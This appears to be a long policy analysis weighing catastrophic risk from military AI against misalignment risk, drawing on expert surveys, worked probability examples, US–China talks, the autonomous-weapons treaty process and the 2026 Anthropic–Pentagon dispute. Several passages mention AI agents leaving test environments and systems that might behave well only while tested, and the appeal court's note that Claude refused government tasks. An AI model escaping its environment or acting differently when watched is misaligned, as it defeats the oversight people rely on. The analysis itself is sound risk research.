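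A survey can reach far more people than a tournament, but the result depends heavily on who replies. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question. Their median was between 40 and 60 percent before the event began, presumably because people who attend an event on the dangers of AI are more worried than most.

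Experts also disagree about whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that their beliefs clustered around these two views. Those who see AI as a tool would presumably worry more about the people using it, including militaries, than about the system itself.

### The 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios

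One survey compared war with misalignment directly. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then estimate the probability of each explanation:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
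- **Influence-seeking:** developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Easily measured goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- **War:** "some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI", causes the catastrophe.
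- **Misuse:** one or more actors cause it by intentionally misusing AI.
- **Other scenarios.**

The definition of war also required that the catastrophe would not have happened without the developments in AI, and that its immediate cause was a deliberate human act, such as an attack with nuclear weapons or weapons that rely on AI.

The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The means were between 15 and 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other".

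These figures put war level with superintelligence, but three of the five scenarios, including superintelligence, involve misaligned AI. The median respondent gave those three a total of 50 percent, four or five times the median for war. Dividing misalignment into three scenarios may have raised its total, and splitting war into nuclear, biological and conventional war might have done the same.

Respondents also disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, yet 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers on superintelligence ranged from 5 to 20 percent, and for some scenarios the spread was twice as wide. Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random)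 to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

The scenarios also overlap, so the estimate for war is not an estimate of the risk from military AI. Clarke and colleagues handled some of the overlap with rules, such as excluding from misuse anything that happened in a war that AI had made possible. Other cases are still hard to classify. If two armies race to build AI and one of them releases an unsafe system that takes over the world, the catastrophe counts as superintelligence, although military rivalry helped to cause it. If a state bombs a rival's civilian data centres and the war that follows ends civilisation, the catastrophe counts as war, although no army had used AI. A fully automated nuclear launch fits none of the five scenarios very well.

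The researchers published only a summary, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives more of the results. The median respondent put the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10 percent. Multiplying this by the median for war gives roughly 1 percent for war, though a product of two medians may not match any respondent's view. People who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse than technical researchers, at roughly 15 percent versus 10 percent.

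### Later surveys that come close

No later survey appears to have asked researchers the same question. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21 percent if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They gave about 17 percent each for misalignment and for competition between developers or states. The margins of error are about five points or more either way, so these differences do little to show which risk is greater.

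The experts estimated a 21 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The estimate is therefore not the probability of mass death, since it includes events such as a cyberattack that kills nobody but causes more than $100 billion in losses. Misalignment ranked far above war in 2020, when the question concerned existential catastrophe, and slightly below weapons in 2025, when the threshold was much lower.

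Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 researchers' question and added one about the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88 percent of the answers, and a competitive "AI race", which included automated warfare, for 10 percent. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, since the models have learned from what people have written, probably including earlier surveys. The answers are therefore better evidence of what the literature emphasises than of what will happen.

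### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative, although 0.2 percent a year is close to the nuclear specialists' median estimate. A nuclear war counts as "catastrophic" if it kills at least 10 million people.

1. Without military AI, the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 0.2 percent a year. The chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or 4.9 percent.
2. AI raises the yearly chance by a quarter, to 0.25 percent. The 25-year chance becomes 1 − 0.9975²⁵, or 6.1 percent.
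3. AI's share is the difference, about 1.2 percentage points.
4. If 1 percent of such wars ended in human extinction, AI would add about 0.012 points to the chance of extinction, or roughly 1 in 8,000.

Reporting the whole 6.1 percent as the risk from military AI would overstate that risk about fivefold. The next table shows how many percentage points AI would add over 25 years with other inputs.

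| Yearly chance without AI | AI cuts it by a tenth | AI raises it by a tenth | AI raises it by a quarter | AI doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| 0.2% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +4.7 |
| 1% | −2.0 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +17.4 |

Two people can agree on how much risk AI adds while disagreeing about both the baseline risk and the proportion by which AI raises it. A superforecaster who starts from 0.05 percent and thinks AI doubles the risk, and a nuclear specialist who starts from 0.2 percent and thinks AI raises it by a quarter, both conclude that AI adds 0.05 percentage points.

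Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear catastrophe, but Williams and colleagues provide a rough check. Their median specialist expected a policy called "AI risk assessment" to cut that risk to 0.8 of its previous level. This would happen if AI had raised the risk by a quarter and the policy removed the whole increase, because 1 divided by 1.25 is 0.8. On the same assumption, the superforecasters' figure of 0.93 would imply an increase of about 8 percent. AI's contribution would be larger if the policy worked only by making AI safer and left some of the danger in place. It could be smaller if the policy also helped in other ways, such as by getting rival governments to talk.

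Another of their results suggests a smaller effect, because the median participant would not have changed the forecast on learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect. In Guest's estimate for Rethink Priorities, threats to second-strike forces made up the largest part of AI's nuclear risk, so these respondents evidently saw less danger from such threats than Guest did. An increase of either a tenth or a quarter is defensible.

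The share of wars that end in extinction is just as uncertain. Dividing the median extinction forecasts from 2022 by the median catastrophe forecasts gives about 2 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for experts. Those figures are for wars that kill more than 800 million people, and most wars that kill 10 million would be far less likely to end humanity. AI's contribution to extinction risk falls to about 0.001 percentage points if the share is 0.1 percent, and rises to about 0.08 points if it is 7 percent.

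The example leaves out conventional wars, drone swarms, cyberattacks and coups, so it understates the total. It also holds AI's effect constant for 25 years, although the systems will change a great deal in that time.

### Comparing war, accidents and misalignment

Conflict-driven risk has by far the strongest precedents, since great powers have fought wars that killed tens of millions of people and have come close to nuclear war. AI failures are common, but none has killed people on anything like that scale. Misalignment has the weakest precedents. AI agents have left their test environments, which shows that systems can act against their developers' intentions, but the claim that this could lead to human extinction rests on argument rather than precedent.

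| | Conflict-driven risk | Accident risk | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | World wars and nuclear crises, none caused by AI | Many small failures | Unwanted behaviour in tests and some real incidents |
| AI capability required | Existing systems could contribute | Existing systems, if connected to something dangerous | Probably well beyond existing systems |
| Timing | Any year, especially during a crisis | Any year, and more often as use spreads | Mostly later, depending on AI progress |
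| Warning signs | Often visible, but perhaps only minutes in a false alarm | Near misses, if anyone reports them | Possibly hidden, if a system behaves well while people test it |
| Share of catastrophes ending in extinction | Low | Very low, unless the accident starts a war | High |

In the 2022 forecasts, how nuclear and AI risk compare depends on the time horizon. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.5 percent against 0.01 percent), but only about twice as likely by 2100. Experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely by 2030 (1 percent against 0.35 percent), but an AI catastrophe was more likely by 2050 (5 percent against 3.4 percent). Two funders could therefore use the same forecasts and rank the dangers differently if one cares about the next five years and the other about the next 25. These forecasts are four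 years old, however. In 2026, experts gave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, which equals the 2022 experts' figure for a nuclear catastrophe by that date.

Of the three risks, accidents are the most likely to happen but the least likely to cause a global catastrophe on their own. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The forecasters most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A faulty targeting program could easily kill 50 people, but an accident that killed 10 million would almost certainly have to involve something already capable of mass killing, such as a nuclear arsenal. Most of the catastrophic accident risk in armed forces is therefore also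 conflict-driven risk.

One reason to favour work on war is that governments can see a crisis building and try to calm it, while a misaligned system might give no warning. However, researchers can experiment on AI systems before they become dangerous, and they can't run a trial nuclear crisis with real leaders and missiles.

### Why the ranking can reverse

The chance that a risk causes extinction is the chance that it causes a catastrophe multiplied by the share of such catastrophes that end in extinction. One risk can therefore be more likely than another to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction.

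This happened in the superforecasters' answers in 2022. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, against 2 percent of nuclear ones. The difference makes sense because a nuclear war ends when the missiles are gone, and some people will live far from the targets, whereas a hostile AI system could keep looking for survivors. The experts ranked AI first on both measures, but thought it only 1.5 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe and more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

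The same thing can happen to military AI. In the worked example, it adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and 0.012 points to the chance of extinction. Suppose, again for illustration, that misaligned AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the same 25 years and that a fifth of such catastrophes end in extinction. Military AI then ranks slightly higher as a cause of catastrophe, but misalignment is about 17 times as likely to cause extinction. Military AI would rank first on both measures only if the chance of a misalignment catastrophe were below 0.06 percent. Some sceptics believe it is that low, but the experts surveyed this year put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent even if progress is slow.

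Military AI could also raise the chance of extinction through misalignment, by pushing states to build powerful systems in a hurry. If military rivalry were responsible for a tenth of the misalignment risk in this example, it would add 0.02 percentage points to the chance of extinction, more than military AI adds through nuclear war. Someone concerned mainly with extinction might then have more reason to worry about an AI arms race than about the use of chatbots in missile warning centres.

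## Judging what would reduce the risk, compared with misalignment

Spending money on a large risk does little good if nobody knows how to reduce it. To judge a remedy for the dangers of military AI, a funder needs to know what it would change, who has to agree to it, how to check that others comply, and how well similar measures have worked. The table covers the first three points for the remedies that governments and researchers discuss most.

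| Remedy | What it changes | Who must agree | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Who makes the final decision | Each of the nine nuclear-armed states | Hardly at all |
| Reviews of nuclear systems | Errors in warning and command | One government at a time | Only if the government shares the results |
| Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines | How rivals interpret each other's actions | Two or three key states | Often by watching ships and aircraft |
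| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Which weapons states build and use | Ideally every military power | Poorly, because autonomy is in the software |
| Technical standards | How often systems fail | One armed force | Mostly through its own testers |
| Supplier limits | What customers may do with a company's AI | A company and its customer | Through contracts and the model's refusals |

Guest's guesses for Rethink Priorities give a rough idea of how much each remedy could achieve. In these guesses, autonomous weapons, which have received most of the diplomatic attention, account for the smallest share of the nuclear risk that AI adds, and threats to second-strike forces account for the largest. No remedy in the table mainly targets those threats.

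### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never said this together. A month later, Congress used the annual defence act to make it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take deliberate action to carry out a president's nuclear order.

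The statement covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states, doesn't define human control, and gives neither side a way to check on the other. The law declares a policy but sets no penalties, and it applies only to the United States. Neither restricts AI that detects missiles, tracks a rival's submarines or drafts a president's options, so a president who ordered a launch because of a machine's false alarm would have complied with both.

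The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) makes a similar objection, that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

The promise may still have some value. Most governments would probably keep the launch decision for themselves even without it, but Schwartz and Horowitz explained why a desperate leader might automate the decision to make a threat believable. A leader who had publicly promised not to would at least face more objections from allies and generals. The promise addresses at most the 30 percent of the added risk that Guest attributed to delegated launch, and only in the states that make it.

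Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further, at least in words. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In China's account of those talks, Xi said the countries could continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

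Taken literally, Bessent's version would forbid the automatic cannons that defend warships against missiles, which presumably neither leader intended. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding that covers major decisions. It reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Without a published text, it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

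### Reviews of nuclear systems

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. All three assumptions may now be wrong. Reviewers would also need an unusual combination of expertise, because the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

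The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The navy later changed its missile submarines so that a crew needed a code from outside to launch. A review of AI could look for similar weaknesses, such as two warning reports that seem independent but rely on the same model.

A government can conduct a review without anyone else's agreement and benefit from fewer false alarms whatever its rivals do. But a secret review doesn't reassure a rival, and even a perfect review wouldn't stop a government that wanted to strike first. Reviews could also go out of date quickly. Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so a review every five years would miss most of the versions in use.

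Forecasts of how much a policy would reduce nuclear risk are rare. The most relevant is one that Williams and colleagues collected for a policy of "AI risk assessment". The median specialist expected the policy to cut the risk by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster expected a cut of 7 percent. Given each group's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, those cuts equal about 1 percentage point for the specialists and 0.07 points for the superforecasters.

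Those figures assume that governments adopt the policy. A campaign that made adoption 5 percentage points more likely would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points on the specialists' figures and 0.0035 percentage points on the superforecasters'. Since a catastrophe here means more than 10 million deaths, the campaign would prevent at least 5,000 expected deaths on the specialists' figures and at least 350 on the superforecasters'. The campaign's chance of success matters as much as the policy's effect, but no forecaster in the study estimated that chance.

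### Confidence-building measures and unofficial talks

Confidence-building measures are steps short of a treaty, such as hotlines or agreed signals, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Founders Pledge recommends that donors fund work on these measures rather than work towards a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons. It considers strategic risks such as nuclear escalation the gravest danger, and the largest campaign groups mostly leave these aside in favour of humanitarian concerns. It also expects a few states to develop and use most of the systems, so an agreement between those states, perhaps starting with only two, would matter more than one with many members. It argues that confidence-building measures have worked before for technologies that armed forces find useful, and that a ban is not the most tractable option.

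Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* gives more detail. It describes a 2023 workshop at the Center for a New American Security, which Founders Pledge had helped to fund. Officials, officers and researchers discussed a possible "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" between the United States and China, with measures such as:

- a hotline or regular military contacts about uncrewed systems
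- standard signals that show how autonomous a craft is
- areas where both sides limit or prohibit autonomous systems
- a promise to "shoot second", so that armed autonomous systems return fire but never fire first
- sharing what each side learns from accidents and near-accidents

The participants then tried out the ideas in a fictional crisis set in the South China Sea in 2030. One of them said that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. If that was even roughly true, some easy improvements probably remained.

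One of these may only require changing a definition. American and Chinese ships already have rules for meeting at sea, including memoranda that the two governments agreed in 2014 and 2015. But the 2014 memorandum's definition of a military vessel seems to exclude uncrewed ones. Correcting it would take far less negotiation than a treaty.

Some measures would be much easier to check than others. An autonomous boat looks the same as a remotely piloted one because the difference is in the software. Many remotely piloted craft will probably also be able to operate alone if an enemy jams their signals. Observers would therefore have to trust any signal meant to show that a boat is autonomous. It is easier to establish which side fired first or whether a drone entered a prohibited area.

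Prohibited areas could also help protect second-strike forces if they included waters where missile submarines patrol. This would be difficult to negotiate, because a state with better tracking drones would give up an advantage, and a state with submarines would have to reveal roughly where it hides them.

Governments also don't always use the channels they have, and a hotline can help to prevent a misunderstanding only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

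Experts can hold unofficial talks without their governments signing an agreement. American and Chinese experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had discussed military AI for several years before the Lima statement. Their talks may have made agreement easier, but nobody can know what Biden and Xi would have done without them. Such talks can also help negotiators avoid wasted effort. At the 2023 workshop, people who had recently taken part in unofficial talks told the other participants what they thought China would accept.

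By December 2026 the two governments had made some progress, with the September agreement on a safety channel and the Shenzhen understanding, but they do not appear to have concluded an incidents agreement for autonomous systems.

### The treaty talks and the military AI summits

The 128 member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. In November 2026 they held a review conference in Geneva, where a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covered the technology.

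*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the text weakened over the week. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to them, and by half past three they were gone.

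The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, and any of them will be able to block that too. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules.

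The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain produce only voluntary principles, yet they have still lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the document but China didn't. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

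Treaty advocates give several reasons not to give up on a ban. The majority in Geneva maintained that states didn't write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Advocates also argue that voluntary measures leave the decision to the governments that most want the weapons. They object to waiting because armed forces are already using autonomous weapons technology. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that the delay puts civilians at risk.

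Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. The usual model is the 1997 landmine treaty, which governments negotiated separately after failing to agree on a ban in Geneva. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did. Several European states near Russia have since left the treaty because they felt threatened and wanted mines to defend themselves.

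A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would do little to prevent a global catastrophe. Even a treaty with all three would leave decision-support systems unregulated if it covered only autonomous weapons. The humanitarian argument for a ban is stronger.

### Two agreements from 1972

Two arms-control agreements from the same year, one successful and one not, help to test both positions.

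In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep their distance, to avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships, and to use agreed signals. They also met every year to discuss complaints.

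Historians generally regard the agreement as a success, although it didn't end dangerous encounters. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement needed the consent of only two governments, regulated behaviour that both could see, and didn't limit the ships they could build.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further, banning the development, production and stockpiling of an entire class of weapons, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

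The naval agreement supports Founders Pledge's preference for modest rules among a few key states. The failure of the biological weapons ban is a warning to treaty advocates, because software is at least as easy to hide as a laboratory. But confidence-building measures can fail for the same reason if nobody can check them. From 1987, the ban's members exchanged information about their laboratories each year as a confidence-building measure, and the Soviet Union left its weapons programme out of its declarations.

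Treaty advocates can also point out that the ban on biological weapons had some effect. Most countries gave them up, and today no government openly defends having them. A ban on autonomous weapons might create a similar stigma even if some states cheated, though that would be harder for weapons that Ukraine already relies on to defend itself.

The two cases support basing a US–China agreement on rules about visible conduct, such as "shoot second" or prohibited areas. They offer less support for the Shenzhen understanding, because outsiders cannot see whether a human took part in a decision.

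### Technical standards

An armed force can reduce accidents by setting standards for its own systems. It could test warning software against false signals, label every AI-assisted report, and require an analyst to check the report's original sources before passing it on. It can do this without a rival's consent, and auditors can measure the results.

Standards of this kind have spread between enemies before. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea because they wanted Soviet weapons to be secure too, and the Soviets adopted similar controls. Neither side had to trust the other, since each government wanted to prevent its own officers from launching a weapon without permission.

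Standards for military AI should spread most easily where they resemble those locks. No government wants its missile warning system to report an attack that isn't happening. But thorough testing can delay a new system by months, whereas a lock barely affects how well a weapon works. The Pentagon's barrier-removal board, which meets monthly, can waive testing rules that aren't in statute, so a standard may last only as long as officials think the delay is acceptable.

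Daily incentives also favour using AI over checking it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one US official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to make people learn a new skill. A manager could just as easily refuse any AI-assisted report whose author hadn't checked the sources, a rule that would have been useful in the case of the Chinese ship.

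### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can set limits on military use by contract or by training its model to refuse certain tasks. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested how much such limits can achieve.

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that it was the first company to put advanced AI models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis and simulations, among other things. Anthropic had also relaxed its terms for national security customers, but it kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, gives this account of the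 dispute:

1. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".
5. On 6 March, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

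Anthropic accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it believed that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon argued that military software must be available for every lawful purpose. According to DW, its spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two prohibitions would barely have constrained the Pentagon, and Anthropic would have given up little by relying on the law instead. The dispute was largely about who should set the limits.

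The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. The appeal court noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation already under way. A commander could reasonably worry that software might refuse an order during a battle.

The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority thought the department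 had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions about regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the majority's view, the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

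The Pentagon turned to other companies without waiting for the courts. OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relates that the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Removal had taken longer than planned because Claude was part of so many systems.

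Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do. Replacing Claude took about seven months, which caused some disruption, but Michael, who had an obvious interest in saying so, said that users of the Maven targeting system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. One supplier's limit can't prevent a military use that other suppliers allow. If four companies could each do the job and each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all four would refuse only 6 percent of the time. Seeing what happened to Anthropic probably makes the others less likely to refuse.

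Supplier limits would work better if the leading companies adopted them together or if Congress made them law. Even then, Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have blocked most of the routes to nuclear war. They didn't forbid intelligence analysis, the kind of work that led to the false report about the Chinese ship.

The case also exposed a problem with military testing. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the argument applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

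### How misalignment compares

In both fields, a few decision-makers could remove much of the danger. The United States, Russia and China own most nuclear warheads, and a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI. But a state needs a rival's consent to set up a hotline or a prohibited area, whereas a company can make its own model safer on its own initiative. It can't do the same for its competitors' models, and more companies will probably be able to build dangerous systems as the technology spreads.

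Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in military work than in work on misalignment. Armed forces classify their systems, their accidents and often their plans, so a funder may never learn whether a grant made any difference. AI companies keep secrets too, but they sell access to many of their models, and outside researchers can test these and publish the results. The models that companies use internally before release are harder to examine and may be the most dangerous.

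Incentives are mixed in both cases. A developer wants a model that behaves as intended, just as an air force wants a warning system that doesn't raise false alarms. But a company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a rival, and the racing models showed how competition could lead everyone to skip precautions. Military restraint can be even harder, because a government that stops tracking a rival's submarines gives up an advantage and can't be sure that the rival will do the same.

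Alignment researchers also get feedback much faster than researchers on nuclear crises. They can train a model to misbehave, try a remedy, and repeat the experiment hundreds of times with small changes. Researchers on nuclear crises can test software and run wargames, but they have few real crises to learn from, and governments may keep the details secret for decades. Alignment experiments have serious limitations too. A model may behave well only while people are testing it, and results from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones.

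The greatest difference may be in how solutions spread. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to align AI, they could publish it, and companies in the United States and China could adopt it without an agreement between their governments. Most would want to, for much the same reason that the Soviet Union wanted locks on its nuclear weapons. A method that made models much slower or less capable would spread less easily, and would probably need regulation or an international agreement too.

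These comparisons favour work on misalignment, but they are very uncertain. Nobody knows whether any method would reliably align systems far more capable than people, whereas governments already know how to set up a hotline and keep ships apart. A funder who thinks alignment is close to impossible might reasonably expect more from diplomacy. Alignment also wouldn't stop a government from fearing a rival with perfectly obedient AI.

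Part of the military problem is about as tractable as an ordinary engineering problem. A country that reviewed its nuclear systems, used independent sensors and checked intelligence reports more carefully would benefit even if its rivals did nothing, mainly through fewer false alarms and less corrupted information. Threats to second-strike forces are much harder to address, because a country becomes less secure when a rival gets better at tracking its weapons. The only fix it can make alone is to make those weapons harder to find.

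## Setting priorities among catastrophic risks

Several researchers and funders have ranked the dangers facing humanity by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Most of these rankings don't list military AI separately, so readers have to infer its rank from the larger risks that include it.

### How researchers and funders rank military AI

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known numerical ranking. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He gave no figure for military AI, but he guessed that a tenth of all existential risk, which he put at 1 in 6, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. On that estimate, great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, many times more than nuclear war does directly, because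 it makes the other dangers worse. In 2024 Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since the book, but gave no new figure.

Maas and colleagues rank AI used around nuclear weapons as a much greater danger than drone swarms, in a chapter that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge summarises. The ranking covers only dangers within military AI, so it does not show how military AI compares with other risks.

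Founders Pledge gives military AI the clearest priority. Its 2022 report, also posted on a forum as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), called the subject under-studied and under-funded and advised donors to support work on it. Its review this year kept that advice and presented the danger as closer, but shifted the emphasis from strategic risks such as nuclear escalation towards drones that kill individual soldiers. Much of the review's new evidence concerns these drones.

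80,000 Hours has changed its list more. It has ranked AI first since 2016, originally because of systems with goals of their own. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that 80,000 Hours then added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and stopped listing nuclear weapons separately, merging them into great power conflict, though it was still worried about them.

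In January, Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the 80,000 Hours list with great power conflict fifth, behind power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics and a group of emerging challenges. Great power conflict is fourth on a later 80,000 Hours menu, but only because the emerging challenges have moved to a separate heading. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the top three are nearly tied.

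Military AI falls under more than one entry in the 80,000 Hours list. A coup with automated forces would come under power concentration, which ranks second, and a nuclear war that AI helped to cause would come under great power conflict. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the list's exact order is wrong in some ways.

By contrast, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, the overview of AI in its 2026 report, is entirely about military decision-making and names AI in nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term risk. The overview doesn't compare military AI with misaligned AI, so its focus shouldn't be read as a judgement that military AI is more dangerous. The chapter is numbered "Risk 4", but nothing in the overview suggests that the number is a rank.

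The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists combines all the dangers it considers into a single setting of its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, without ranking them. It moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025 to 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest ever. The Bulletin discusses military AI under disruptive technologies, a category it considers alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, so the four-second change can't show how much military AI contributed.

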